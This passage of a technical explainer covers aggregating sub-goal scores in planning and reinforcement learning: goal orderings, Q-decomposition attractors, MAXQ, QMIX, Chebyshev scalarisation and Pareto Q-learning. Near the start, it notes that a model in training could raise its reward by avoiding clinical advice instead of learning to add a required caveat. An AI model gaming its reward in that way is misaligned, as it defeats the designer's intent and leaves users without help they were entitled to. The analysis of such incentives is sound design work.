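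2*q* − 5 × 0.8*q* = −2*q*.

An answer that gives no advice scores 0, and one that gives advice scores −2. Dividing by the total positive weight changes the size of this difference but not its direction. Reversing the penalty's scale, so that a higher score means a lower risk of omitting the caveat, doesn't help either. If that score stays fixed, raising "gives clinical advice" still lowers the total, so dominance fails.

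A flat sum would be monotone here, because it subtracts 4 for the missing caveat whether or not the answer gives advice, for totals of −4 without advice and −2 with it. But it penalises an answer without advice for omitting a caveat it didn't need. GEAR avoids that mistake, but as a result, giving advice lowers the expected score whenever the probability of omitting the caveat is above 0.4. A model in training could therefore raise its reward by avoiding clinical advice instead of learning to add the caveat.

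Whether this is a fault depends on what the designer wants. If advice without the caveat is worse than no advice, "gives clinical advice" is not a goal in Wellman and Doyle's sense, and the score should fall. As with the battery's temperature, the designer can restore monotonicity by replacing the two criteria with a single leaf that ranks advice without the caveat lowest, no advice next and advice with the caveat highest. With the original points, these outcomes score −3, 0 and 2.

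## Can an agent pursue each sub-goal separately and combine the results?

An agent that can score any plan still has to find a good one, and the number of possible plans grows quickly with the number of sub-goals. The agent can simplify the search by finding the best way to achieve each sub-goal separately, then carrying out all of them. Under some strict conditions, this combined plan is optimal for any monotone aggregator. Much of the work on planning and reinforcement learning with several goals deals with cases where those conditions fail.

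### When separate choices are enough

Suppose the agent makes one choice *cᵢ* for each sub-goal *i*, every combination of choices is possible, and each sub-goal's score *uᵢ*(*cᵢ*) depends only on its own choice.

1. For each sub-goal, pick a choice *cᵢ*\* with the highest score.
2. The agent can make all these choices together, because no choice restricts another.
3. Any other combination has *uᵢ*(*cᵢ*) ≤ *uᵢ*(*cᵢ*\*) for every *i*, so it scores no higher on any leaf.
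4. Dominance passes up the hierarchy when every aggregator is monotone, so no other combination scores higher at the root.

The agent doesn't need to know the weights. The robot can separately choose a camera setting for mapping and a drill bit for sampling, as long as neither choice affects the other.

The proof also assumes that outcomes are certain. Under uncertainty, choosing the highest expected score on each leaf can lower the expected minimum, as with the robot's risky plan.

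### Ten hours for two sub-goals

Now suppose the robot has ten hours of battery power, and a sub-goal that gets *t* hours scores √(*t*/10). The best mapping plan and the best sampling plan each use all ten hours, so the robot cannot carry out both. If it starts with mapping, no time is left for sampling and the mean score is 0.5, whereas five hours on each would give a mean of 0.71.

With a shared budget, the best plan depends on the aggregator. An even split is best for the minimum, the product and the equal-weight mean. If mapping has a weight of 2/3 in a weighted sum, the best split is eight hours for mapping and two for sampling, which scores 0.745. The agent can still discard any mapping plan that takes more hours and scores lower than another, but it can't choose among the rest without considering sampling.

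For a weighted sum, the designer can sometimes restore separate planning by subtracting a penalty for each unit of the shared resource a module uses. If the penalty is about 0.037 points per hour, a mapping module that maximises its weighted score minus the penalty selects about eight hours, and a sampling module selects about two. The designer finds this penalty by raising it until the selected hours add up to ten. This works here because each extra hour adds less to a module's score than the one before. If scores rose in proportion to time, each module would select all ten hours at a low penalty and none at a high one.

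### Goals that undo each other

Sub-goals can interfere even when there is enough time and fuel for all of them. In the Sussman anomaly, the standard example in AI planning, block C sits on block A, and block B is beside them on the table. The goal is A on B and B on C.

As with the tower described earlier, a planner that starts with "A on B" has to take A off again to move B. A planner that starts with "B on C" puts B on C at once, but A is then at the bottom of the pile, and the planner has to take the pile apart to reach it. The best plan mixes steps from both. It moves C to the table, puts B on C, then puts A on B.

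Koehler and Hoffmann (2011), in *On Reasonable and Forced Goal Orderings*, also study reasonable orders, in which achieving goal Y no later than goal X saves the agent from undoing X. An order is forced if no plan can achieve Y once the agent has achieved X without Y. They prove that checking for either order is PSPACE-hard, as hard as solving the original planning problem.

They therefore use a quicker test that finds some of the reasonable orders. Y goes before X if every action that could achieve Y without undoing X needs a condition that cannot hold while X does. In the three-block example, B can be moved only when nothing is on top of it, which is impossible while A is on B, so "B on C" goes before "A on B". The planner sorts the goals into an ordered list of groups, called a goal agenda. It achieves the first group, then the first and second groups together, and so on. This can greatly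 reduce the search, because each stage starts with the earlier groups already achieved.

Pursuing sub-goals in a good order doesn't guarantee an efficient plan. In the Sussman anomaly, a planner that follows the agenda achieves "B on C" in one move and then needs four more, while the best plan takes three.

### Passing needs and effects up a tree

Some agents choose from a library of ready-made plans instead of planning from scratch. *Theoretical and Experimental Results on the Goal-Plan Tree Problem* (Shaw, Farwer and Bordini, 2008) describes the structure of such a library as a goal-plan tree, in which goals and plans alternate. A goal needs only one of the plans below it, but a plan needs all of the sub-goals below it. The agent can detect many conflicts by passing summaries up the tree, much as it does with scores.

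For resources, the summary is a range. One of their trees describes a Mars rover that has to drive to a site, analyse the soil and transmit the results, either directly or after driving closer to its lander. Suppose the drive takes 3 units of energy, the analysis 2, and transmission either 2 if direct or 5 if the rover drives closer first. The plan then needs at least 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 units and at most 3 + 2 + 5 = 10. Two such experiments are therefore safe with 20 units and impossible with fewer than 14. In between, the rover has to choose its plans with both experiments in mind. These sums can overstate the need if one action serves two goals, as with shared steps in an attack tree.

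Effects need a different summary. *Reasoning about the Executability of Goal-Plan Trees*, by Yao, de Silva and Logan, records what must hold before an action, what must hold throughout it, and what it brings about. A condition is necessary for a goal if it applies to every way of achieving it, and contingent if it applies only to some. A plan's necessary preconditions are the necessary preconditions of its steps, except any that earlier steps may establish.

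Suppose the rover has to stand still while it drills. Only one of the two plans for transmitting the results involves driving, so the movement is a contingent effect. The rover can transmit while it drills if it transmits directly. If both plans involved driving, the movement would be a necessary effect, and the rover would have to finish one goal before starting the other.

Summaries don't make the whole problem easy, because Shaw and colleagues proved that deciding whether any schedule achieves all the top-level goals within the available resources is NP-complete. In their experiments, an agent with 30 goals and five types of resource started only the goals it had enough resources to complete, and it finished every goal it started. With low or medium resources, it achieved 36–96% more goals than an agent that started everything, in about the same time. The second agent was a weak baseline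 because it did no checking, and the experiment counted goals without accounting for how much each was worth.

### Adding up learned values

In reinforcement learning, an agent often learns a Q-value for each action, which is the total reward it can expect if it takes that action now and continues in a certain way afterwards. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor for each step of delay. Learning Q-values separately for each sub-goal can greatly reduce the number of situations the agent has to learn about. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a rabbit that looks for food and avoids a wolf on a grid of 25 squares. The rabbit, food and wolf can be arranged in 15,625 ways, but a module that tracks only the rabbit and the food has to deal with just 625.

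In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003), each sub-agent has its own reward and reports its Q-values to an arbitrator, which takes the action with the highest summed Q-value. The result depends on what each sub-agent assumes about the future.

Suppose one goal lies a step to the left and another a step to the right. Each is worth 1, reaching either one ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.9. If each sub-agent assumes that it will control all later actions, they report these values:

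| Action | Left sub-agent | Right sub-agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Move right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The agent waits, faces the same choice at the next step, and waits again, so it never reaches either goal. Each 0.9 is a correct forecast of what one sub-agent could achieve alone, but the two forecasts can't both come true. The true value of waiting is at most 0.9.

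*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) calls such a state an attractor. If the two goals are worth *r*₁ and *r*₂ and the discount factor is γ, the agent waits whenever γ(*r*₁ + *r*₂) is greater than both *r*₁ and *r*₂. With γ = 0.9, it moves only if one goal is worth at least nine times as much as the other. Breaking ties at random doesn't help, because waiting has a strictly higher combined value than moving toward either goal.

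Attractors can also occur when the agent could collect everything. In another of their examples, three fruits are each two steps away in different directions, and a wall blocks the fourth. Walking into the wall leaves all three fruits two steps away, for a total of 3γ². Moving towards one fruit takes the agent further from the others, for a total of γ + 2γ³. At γ = 0.9 these totals are 2.43 and 2.36, so the agent walks into the wall forever.

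Russell and Zimdars fix this by having each sub-agent learn the value of what the whole agent will actually do. They use Sarsa, which updates each value from the action the agent takes next, whereas ordinary Q-learning uses the best next action for that sub-agent, whether or not the agent takes it. If the agent in the first example intends to go left after waiting, the left sub-agent values waiting at 0.9 and the right one at 0. The total is 0.9, so the agent moves at once.

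With sub-agents that can all observe the full state, the repair gives the best policy for the sum of the rewards:

1. Each sub-agent's value is its immediate reward plus γ times its value for the arbitrator's next action.
2. Adding these equations gives the same equation for the totals, because every sub-agent refers to the same next action.
3. The arbitrator chooses that action to maximise the total. The totals therefore satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, whose only solution is the set of optimal values for the whole problem.

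Laroche and colleagues call this approach "empathic" and note its main limitation, which is that a sub-agent that sees only part of the state can't always predict the arbitrator's next action. The guarantee therefore fails in the cases where splitting up the problem saves the most work. Each sub-agent can instead assume that future actions will be random. This avoids attractors but makes the agent too cautious. For example, it would avoid a safe bridge because random steps might lead off the edge.

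The experiments compared these methods in a simplified version of Pac-Man with one sub-agent for each possible fruit. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the agent whose sub-agents each assumed it was in control went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. Lowering γ to 0.4 made this agent nearly optimal, but a low discount factor also makes an agent short-sighted. The empathic agent was nearly optimal at γ = 0.9, although its sub-agents saw only part of the state. When noise was added to the rewards, the empathic agent did better than the agent with γ = 0.4, even when the empathic agent's noise had 100 times the variance.

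The sub-agents also need the same discount factor. Suppose mapping has a factor of 0.5 and sampling has 0.9, and at a certain step the robot can earn either 1 point for mapping or 0.8 for sampling. One step earlier, it values sampling at 0.72 and mapping at 0.5, so it plans to sample, but when the step arrives it prefers mapping. To stick to its plan, the robot has to remember how much time has passed and keep reducing the weight of mapping accordingly.

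Nor does the proof cover other aggregators. For the minimum or the product of the returns, the sub-agents' equations don't combine in this way.

### Where a subtask leaves the agent

An agent may also pursue its sub-goals one after another. For this case, Thomas Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* splits the value of starting a subtask into the reward earned during the subtask and the reward earned afterwards while completing the parent task. Each part may in turn involve smaller subtasks.

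For example, suppose the robot has to return to base from a crater with two exits. The north exit is 3 minutes away and 10 minutes from the base. The south exit is 4 minutes away and 2 minutes from the base. If each minute counts as −1, leaving by the north exit and then returning to base has a value of −3 − 10 = −13, while going by the south exit has a value of −4 − 2 = −6.

If the robot learns "leave the crater" without regard to the rest of the journey, it learns to take the north exit because that exit is closer. This policy is recursively optimal, meaning each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it. A hierarchically optimal policy, which is the best overall policy that the hierarchy allows, takes the south exit. Taking the north exit improves the score on the subtask but doesn't hold the other sub-goals fixed, because the choice of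 exit also changes the journey that follows.

MAXQ converges to a recursively optimal policy. In three test domains, it converged much faster than ordinary Q-learning when each subtask could ignore irrelevant parts of the state. The agent can also use the learned values to reconsider its choice at every step instead of finishing each subtask, which can improve on the recursively optimal policy.

To achieve hierarchical optimality, the agent has to account for the value of the state where a subtask ends. This value may depend on everything the agent will do afterwards, so it can be hard to represent compactly. *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition* (Marthi, Russell and Andre, 2012) makes the representation more compact in many cases by building these exit values from the Q-values at higher levels of the hierarchy.

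### Monotone mixing for teams

Monotone aggregation is also used to train teams of agents. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) describes QMIX, a method for training agents together when they will later have to act separately. Each agent has values for its own actions, and during training a neural network combines these into one value for the team. The network's weights are never negative, so the team value is monotone in each agent's value.

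This lets each agent act alone. The agents' choices don't restrict one another, so by the proof at the start of the section, combining their individually best actions gives the highest team value. An earlier method, VDN, achieved the same result by adding up the agents' values. QMIX can represent many more team values because its mixing function can be non-linear and change with the state. It outperformed VDN on combat tasks in the video game StarCraft II.

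But agreement between the agents' choices and the learned team value doesn't ensure that the learned value is correct. QMIX can't represent a task in which the best action for one agent depends on what another does at the same moment, just as no separate score for wine could represent the dinner guest's preferences. Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted QMIX*, illustrate this with two agents that have three actions each:

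| | Second agent: 1 | Second agent: 2 | Second agent: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent: 1 | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| First agent: 2 | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| First agent: 3 | −12 | 0 | 0 |

Action 1 is the best choice if the other agent also takes it, and the worst otherwise. QMIX can therefore only approximate the table, which it does by minimizing squared error. In the closest monotone approximation the paper gives, −12 replaces the 8 and the other entries stay the same, which leads the agents to a payoff of 0.

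The arithmetic doesn't support this. That approximation has a squared error of 20² = 400. Another monotone approximation keeps the 8 and puts −6 in the other eight cells. Its squared error is 8 × 6² = 288, and it leads the agents to the right actions. An exact calculation would therefore not fail on this table, though a learner that improves gradually might still settle on a worse approximation.

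It does fail if each agent has a fourth action that pays the same as actions 2 and 3. The best monotone approximation that still selects the payoff of 8 then has an error of 518. A monotone approximation that puts about −9.1 in all seven cells involving action 1 has an error of 343, and makes both agents avoid that action.

The paper's remedy, which counts the error on the best joint action in full and gives all other errors less weight, still works. When the other errors count for a tenth as much, the two approximations in the larger table have total errors of 52 and 150, and the one that selects the 8 is now closer. Rashid and colleagues prove that a small enough weight always recovers the best joint action if the learner can store a separate value for every case. The learner doesn't know the best joint action in advance, so one practical version gives full weight to any joint action whose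 value the approximation underestimates. This version solved a hunting task on which QMIX had failed.

### Exact rules for "or" and "and"

In 2020, Geraud Nangue Tasse, Steven James and Benjamin Rosman showed how an agent can combine learned values exactly in tasks that end when it reaches one of several end states. The agent learns a separate value for each end state, rather than only one for the best of them.

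Suppose a robot gets a reward of -0.1 for each step and 1 for picking up the right kind of object, which ends the task. A red cube and a blue ball are each two steps away, and the first step toward either is to the left. A red ball is five steps to the right. The robot has learned the tasks "pick up something red" and "pick up a ball", and now has to pick up a red ball.

With ordinary values, a step to the left is worth 0.8 for both tasks, because the cube there satisfies one task and the blue ball satisfies the other. A step to the right is worth 0.6 for both, since the robot could still turn back. Using the minimum of the two values to represent "and" therefore sends the robot left, where there is no red ball.

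When each task has a separate value for each object, the cube's value is 0.8 for "red" but −0.2 for "ball", so its minimum is −0.2. The blue ball's minimum is also −0.2, because it is not red. The red ball's value is 0.5 for both tasks, so the robot goes right, toward the red ball.

The method is exact because the cost of reaching an object is the same in every task. If that cost is *c* and the two tasks pay *r*₁ and *r*₂ for the object, then

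min(*r*₁ − *c*, *r*₂ − *c*) = min(*r*₁, *r*₂) − *c*.

The maximum works the same way for "or", and so does a weighted average. A product does not, because subtracting *c* from both rewards changes the product by an amount that depends on the rewards.

The tasks must therefore share the same deterministic environment and step rewards, differ only in their end-state rewards, and have no discounting. The full system also includes "not", which requires every end state to give one of two fixed rewards. Its "and" means a single end state that satisfies both tasks, so it doesn't cover the robot's original mission to map, sample and return during one trip.

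### Sub-agents without a common scale

All the methods that add values need the sub-agents' rewards to be on comparable scales. In the rabbit example, a programmer might combine a food module with a wolf module that someone else wrote. If the wolf module's rewards are ten times as large, the rabbit will attend almost entirely to the wolf.

Sooraj Bhat, Charles Isbell and Michael Mateas argued in 2006 that no general method of arbitration can avoid this problem. They treated the modules as voters and applied a version of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem from social choice theory. As Simpkins and Isbell summarise the result, no rule for choosing among three or more actions can meet all of these conditions:

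- **Universality:** it works for any set of modules.
- **Unanimity:** if every module prefers an action, the agent takes it.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the comparison of two actions doesn't depend on whether a third is available.
- **Scale invariance:** rescaling one module's values doesn't change the choice.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single module always gets its way.

Combining the modules' rankings by majority vote can fail to produce an overall ranking. Suppose three modules rank the actions as left, wait, right; wait, right, left; and right, left, wait. Two of the three rank left above wait, two rank wait above right, and two rank right above left. These majority preferences form a cycle, so any choice has to depend on something other than these comparisons.

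A designer can avoid the problem by giving up one condition. If all values are positive and only their units differ, the agent can multiply them, since changing the unit of one factor never changes the ranking. This gives up universality, because it excludes modules with negative values, such as one that penalises being eaten. Adding the values instead gives up scale invariance.

Bhat and colleagues proposed giving up non-dictatorship by adding an arbitrator with its own reward. In Simpkins and Isbell's version, Arbi-Q, the arbitrator learns which module should choose the action in each situation. It never compares the modules' values, so their scales don't matter. When the experimenters multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, summing the modules' Sarsa values worked less well, but Arbi-Q's performance did not fall. When the scales were comparable, the two methods scored similarly, even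 though Arbi-Q was trained directly on the score used to compare them.

The arbitrator's reward has to specify how much food is worth a given risk from the wolf, so the designer still makes the trade-off that an aggregator would otherwise express. Arbi-Q also follows only one module at a time. If the food module's highest-ranked move leads towards the wolf and the wolf module's leads away from the food, Arbi-Q can't choose a third move that both modules rank second.

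## How does this compare with scalarisation and Pareto methods in reinforcement learning?

All the methods for combining sub-agents need a designer to set the trade-off between sub-goals before the agent learns. Multi-objective reinforcement learning also covers cases where the designer has not yet set it. The agent can still use scalarisation, which turns its vector of expected returns into one number to maximise, or it can look for the whole Pareto front and let someone choose from those options.

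The most common rule is linear scalarisation, which takes a weighted sum of the returns. As a hierarchy, it is a tree in which every leaf sits directly below the root, and any deeper tree of weighted sums reduces to this form. Linear scalarisation is popular because the agent can weight each reward as it arrives and then maximise the total with any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

### Policies that no weights select

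Suppose an agent has three policies, with expected returns of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). No policy dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. But no weighted sum with non-negative weights ranks the balanced policy first, as we saw earlier for three options with the same scores.

The reason is visible when the three policies are plotted as points, with one objective on each axis. All points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and maximising the sum means moving that line outwards until it touches the last policy. The balanced policy, (0.4, 0.4), sits in a dent in the front because the line through the other two, (1, 0) and (0, 1), passes further out, through (0.5, 0.5). The moving line therefore always touches one of the other two last. In general, a weighted sum can select only policies on the boundary of the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that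 contains all the points.

Chebyshev scalarisation can reach into the dent. The designer chooses an ideal point *z*, usually the best possible value of each objective, and the agent minimises its largest weighted shortfall:

max over *i* of *wᵢ*(*zᵢ* − *xᵢ*)

With an ideal point of (1, 1) and weights of 0.5, the policies score as follows:

| Policy | Weighted shortfalls | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
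| (0, 1) | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.3 |

The balanced policy ranks highest under this rule. With equal weights and an ideal value of 1 for every objective, the rule ranks policies exactly as the minimum does, because the objective with the lowest score has the largest shortfall.

Changing the weights can change which policy is selected. To select a particular policy *x* on the front that falls short of the ideal on every objective, the designer can make each weight proportional to 1/(*zᵢ* − *xᵢ*), so that all of *x*'s weighted shortfalls are equal. A policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smaller than *x*'s would have to beat *x* on every objective, which is impossible because *x* is on the front.

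The Chebyshev rule also shares the minimum's main weakness. Policies worth (1, 0) and (0.9, 0) both have a largest shortfall of 0.5, so the agent may choose the second even though the first dominates it. The maximum also has kinks, which can make training by small steps harder. *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a smoothed version of the rule to train agents that allocate a simulated city's resources, because some of its problems have fronts with dents.

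### Mixing policies at random

An agent can also improve on the balanced policy, which returns (0.4, 0.4), by tossing a coin before each run and following the policy that returns (1, 0) on heads and the one that returns (0, 1) on tails. The expected return of this mixture is (0.5, 0.5), which dominates (0.4, 0.4), so a designer who cares only about averages over many runs never needs the balanced policy. The Chebyshev rule also ranks the mixture higher when applied to expected returns, since the mixture's largest weighted shortfall is 0.25 and the balanced policy's is 0.3.

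The mixture is a poor substitute for the balanced policy when each run matters by itself. Every run ends at (1, 0) or (0, 1), so the product of the two returns is always 0, whereas the balanced policy guarantees 0.16. Random choices can also be hard to justify to the people they affect. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives the example of medical treatment, where a randomised policy may treat two patients in the same condition differently. Practitioners would have to explain that the decision was partly random.

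Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, show what the Pareto front looks like when the agent may randomise and cares about its long-run average on each objective. The achievable averages form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents. Each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. For each edge of the front, there are deterministic policies at the two ends that differ in only one state, so the agent can reach any point on the edge by randomising in that state alone.

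The right probability is not always obvious. Suppose policy 1 visits the state in 20% of steps and policy 2 visits it in 60%, and the designer wants the point halfway between them. Luo and Pappas's formula tells the agent to take policy 1's action with probability

(0.5 × 0.2)/(0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25.

Policy 1's action takes the agent away from the state for three times as long on average. If the agent chooses it on a quarter of its visits to the state, the trips that follow take up half of all steps.

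Even when the Pareto front has no dents, weights don't fully describe what the designer wants. In the example with three policies, equal weights give every mixture of (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same score, and unequal weights select either (1, 0) or (0, 1). A designer who wants the even mixture has to specify it another way, such as by maximising the product of the expected returns.

### Why nonlinear rules need a memory

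An ordinary reinforcement learner works out the value of a state from the next reward and the value of the state that follows. This works for a weighted sum because the past affects every option equally. If *p* is the reward vector the agent has already collected and *f* is the one it will collect, then

*w* · (*p* + *f*) = *w* · *p* + *w* · *f*.

The first term is the same whatever the agent does next, so the agent can forget it.

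When utility is the minimum of the sub-goals, the agent has to remember how much it has collected for each one. Suppose the survey robot has one action left, which can add 0.3 to either mapping or sampling. If it has collected 0.5 for mapping and 0.1 for sampling, it should sample, because that raises the minimum to 0.4, while mapping leaves it at 0.1. If the amounts are reversed, it should map. The robot could be in the same place with the same battery charge in both cases, so a policy that depends only on place and charge must choose the wrong action in one of them.

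The designer can fix this by adding the past reward to the state. The robot then tracks its place, its charge, and its mapping and sampling scores so far. Its only reward comes at the end of the run and is the aggregator's value for the total. This is an ordinary problem with a single reward, so the usual recursion works again, whether the designer uses one aggregator or a hierarchy of them.

Tracking past reward makes the problem much larger. If the agent tracks ten levels of past reward on each of three leaves, the number of states can grow a thousandfold. With discounting, it must also track how much time has passed, because the same reward adds less to the total later in the run.

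This remedy suits a designer who aggregates each run and then averages over runs. If the designer averages first, a memory of the current run is not enough, and the agent has to evaluate its policy as a whole. Suppose a coin toss gives the robot (1, 0) on heads. That result's contribution to the minimum of the two averages depends on what the robot would have received on tails, which no record of this run contains.

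### Learning with a nonlinear rule

For this second case, Luo and Pappas prove that if a scalarisation is strictly increasing in the agent's performance on each objective, every best policy is Pareto-optimal. They also prove that the agent can achieve the best result by mixing at most *K* deterministic Pareto-optimal policies, where *K* is the number of objectives.

The first part is the earlier result that a strictly monotone rule always picks a winner on the Pareto front. The second part holds because the winner lies on a face of the polytope with at most *K* − 1 dimensions. By Carathéodory's theorem, any point on such a face is a mixture of at most *K* of its corners, and each corner is a deterministic policy. With three leaves, the robot would never need to mix more than three deterministic policies.

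The proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and assumes that each fixed policy eventually settles into the same group of states wherever the agent starts. It does not cover the minimum or the Chebyshev rule, because neither is strictly increasing. In a case study, Luo and Pappas apply their results to a sensor that decides when to use energy to transmit its estimates. They can compute its exact Pareto front without repeatedly solving the underlying decision problem with different weights.

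Even when the best policy is known to be on the Pareto front, the agent must still find it from experience. Policy-gradient methods search for it by repeatedly adjusting a policy in the direction that seems to improve its score. With a nonlinear scalarisation *f*, that direction depends on the slope of *f* at the policy's true expected returns, which the agent can only estimate.

Errors in the estimate don't average out. If *f* is the sum of the logarithms of the returns, its slope with respect to a return *J* is 1/*J*. Suppose the true return is 0.5 and the agent's estimate is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. The estimate is right on average, but the slope averages (2.5 + 1.67)/2 = 2.08 instead of 2, so on average the agent gives this objective slightly too much weight.

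*Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2026) studies this bias for concave scalarisations, which include many rules that favour balanced results. Ignoring logarithmic factors, earlier guarantees for policy-gradient methods required a number of samples proportional to 1/ε⁴ to get within ε of the best score, so halving the error took 16 times as much data. The paper's method needs a number proportional to 1/ε², so halving the error takes four times as much. This is the best possible rate and the same as with a single reward.

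Their method imitates a very large batch of runs at a low average cost:

1. Start with the slope estimated from a single run.
2. Draw a random level *q*, where each level has probability 1/2^*q*, and collect 2^*q* runs.
3. Estimate the slope from all these runs and again from only the first half of them. Multiply the difference by 2^*q* and add it to the starting estimate.

The factor 2^*q* offsets the chance of drawing that level, so on average the corrections add up to the difference between a one-run estimate and an estimate from the largest permitted batch. If *f* is smooth enough, the main part of the bias cancels by itself and the simpler method reaches the same rate. Common fairness rules are smooth enough if every return stays above some positive value. Neither guarantee covers the minimum or the Chebyshev rule, because their slopes change abruptly.

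Less evidence exists about how nonlinear rules behave in large neural networks. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) warns that such rules can lose information and become unstable when objectives conflict. However, the methods it compares all rely on linear scalarisation, so its experiments don't test the warning.

They did measure a difficulty with linear scalarisation itself. Their agents learn with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which makes an action more likely when it has a positive advantage, meaning the action does better than the policy's average. An action's advantages on different objectives can have opposite signs. In their experiments, adding the weighted advantages before each update cancelled as much as 50–65% of their total size.

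Some cancellation is correct, since a weighted sum should be zero for an action whose weighted gains and losses balance. But cancellation can do harm because PPO also limits how far each update can go. Suppose an action has an advantage of +2 on speed and −1 on energy, both weighted 0.5, and training has already made it 30% more likely. If PPO stops rewarding increases beyond 20%, the combined advantage of +0.5 has no further effect. Ambadkar and colleagues apply the limit to each objective separately and weight the results afterwards. The speed term then stops raising the action's probability, but the energy term still lowers it.

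They compared the two orders using hypervolume, the size of the region of score combinations that the learned policies dominate, measured from a fixed reference point. On a simulated humanoid with two objectives, hypervolume was 376,000 when they weighted last and 150,000 when they weighted first. On a simulated one-legged hopper, the values were much closer, at 130,000 and 123,000 respectively. The way an agent optimises can therefore make it miss much of a Pareto front that its scalarisation could in principle reach.

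### Pareto Q-learning step by step

To cover a Pareto front by scalarisation, a designer has to train the agent repeatedly with different weights, an approach called an outer loop. Pareto Q-learning, which Kristof Van Moffaert and Ann Nowé introduced in 2014, finds many solutions in one training run by storing a set of return vectors for each action instead of one value.

1. For each state and action, the agent stores the average immediate reward vector and, separately, a set of vectors for what it could collect afterwards.
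2. After taking an action, it gathers the return vectors of every action available in the next state and discards the dominated ones. The rest become the stored set for the action it just took.
3. To get that action's total returns, it multiplies each stored vector by the discount factor and adds the immediate reward.
4. It decides what to try next by comparing the actions' sets, for example by their hypervolume or by how many undominated vectors they contribute.
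5. After training, someone chooses a vector from the starting state's front. The agent takes an action whose set contains that vector, subtracts the immediate reward, divides by the discount factor, and looks for the resulting vector in the next state.

For example, suppose the robot can go north or south, and ignore discounting. Going north earns (0.2, 0) for mapping and sampling, and the robot can then earn (0.6, 0), (0.1, 0.5) or (0.1, 0.4). It discards the last, leaving totals of (0.8, 0) and (0.3, 0.5). Going south earns (0, 0.3), and the robot can then earn (0.3, 0.4) or (0.1, 0.3). It discards the second, leaving a total of (0.3, 0.7).

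At the start, (0.3, 0.7) dominates (0.3, 0.5), so the front consists of (0.8, 0) and (0.3, 0.7). If the designer picks (0.3, 0.7), the robot goes south, subtracts (0, 0.3) and chooses its next action by looking for the remaining (0.3, 0.4).

The last step depends on the separate storage in step 1, because the agent has to know which part of a total it has already received. Random outcomes make this tracking harder. If an action can lead to three states with ten undominated vectors each, the agent has 1,000 ways to choose one plan for each state.

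### Three learners compared

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, compared Pareto Q-learning with a simpler method that learns one value per objective for each action, then picks actions by either a linear or a Chebyshev rule. They trained the simpler method separately for each set of weights on a grid with steps of 0.1 and repeated every experiment ten times.

The first environment was Deep Sea Treasure, where a submarine chooses among ten treasures. More valuable treasures are further away, and each step carries a penalty of 1. The designers of this version gave its Pareto front many concave regions to make the problem difficult for weighted sums. The linear and Chebyshev learners each used 11 sets of weights and trained for 400,000 steps with each set.

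| Method | Solutions found | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |
| True front | 10 | 801.84 |

The linear learner found only the nearest and farthest treasures. The Chebyshev learner found those two and a third that varied between runs. Pareto Q-learning missed one solution and levelled off after about 60,000 steps, while the other two kept changing until about 150,000.

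The hypervolumes make the linear learner look much better than it was. Its two solutions cover 97% of the true front's hypervolume, mostly because Shah and Jeewa measured from a reference point with a cost of 50, although even the longest trip has a discounted cost of less than 9. With a reference cost of 10, its share would have been about 58%.

However, the missing solutions matter only to a designer who rules out mixing policies across runs. The Chebyshev learner's usual third solution collects a treasure worth 1.96 with a penalty of about 4.1, both discounted. An agent that seeks the most distant treasure in 40.5% of runs and the nearest one in the rest has the same average penalty but collects an average treasure of 8.1.

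The second environment, Four-Room, has three objectives, one for each type of shape the agent can collect, and its true front is unknown. The linear learner did better here, with a hypervolume of 71.38 against 49 for the Chebyshev learner. It also found more solutions, 12 against 9 in the study's table but 14 against 11 in its text. By either count, most of the 64 sets of weights produced no new solution. Pareto Q-learning could not be used because Four-Room has too many combinations of states and actions for it to store.

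Both scalarised learners also found solutions during training and later lost them. Shah and Jeewa suspect that each rule favours certain regions of the front. For the Chebyshev learner, the broken recursion is another likely cause. This learner compares only future returns with the ideal point, leaving out rewards already collected, so its choices in different states may not form the policy that the rule would select.

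Shah and Jeewa conclude that researchers should move from repeated scalarisation to methods that learn many solutions at once. Their results support this for small problems with non-convex Pareto fronts. But the evidence for Pareto Q-learning comes from one small environment, and the lack of Four-Room results for it is a serious limitation.

### Discarding dominated sub-plans

Pareto Q-learning saves computation by discarding dominated vectors at every state, and an agent with a goal hierarchy can do the same at every composite goal. Suppose the robot has two science plans, and the second scores at least as well as the first on both mapping and sampling. Replacing the first with the second in any complete mission lowers no leaf score. If every aggregator is monotone, the replacement cannot lower the root's score either, by the dominance proof. The robot can therefore discard the first plan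 before it considers how to return.

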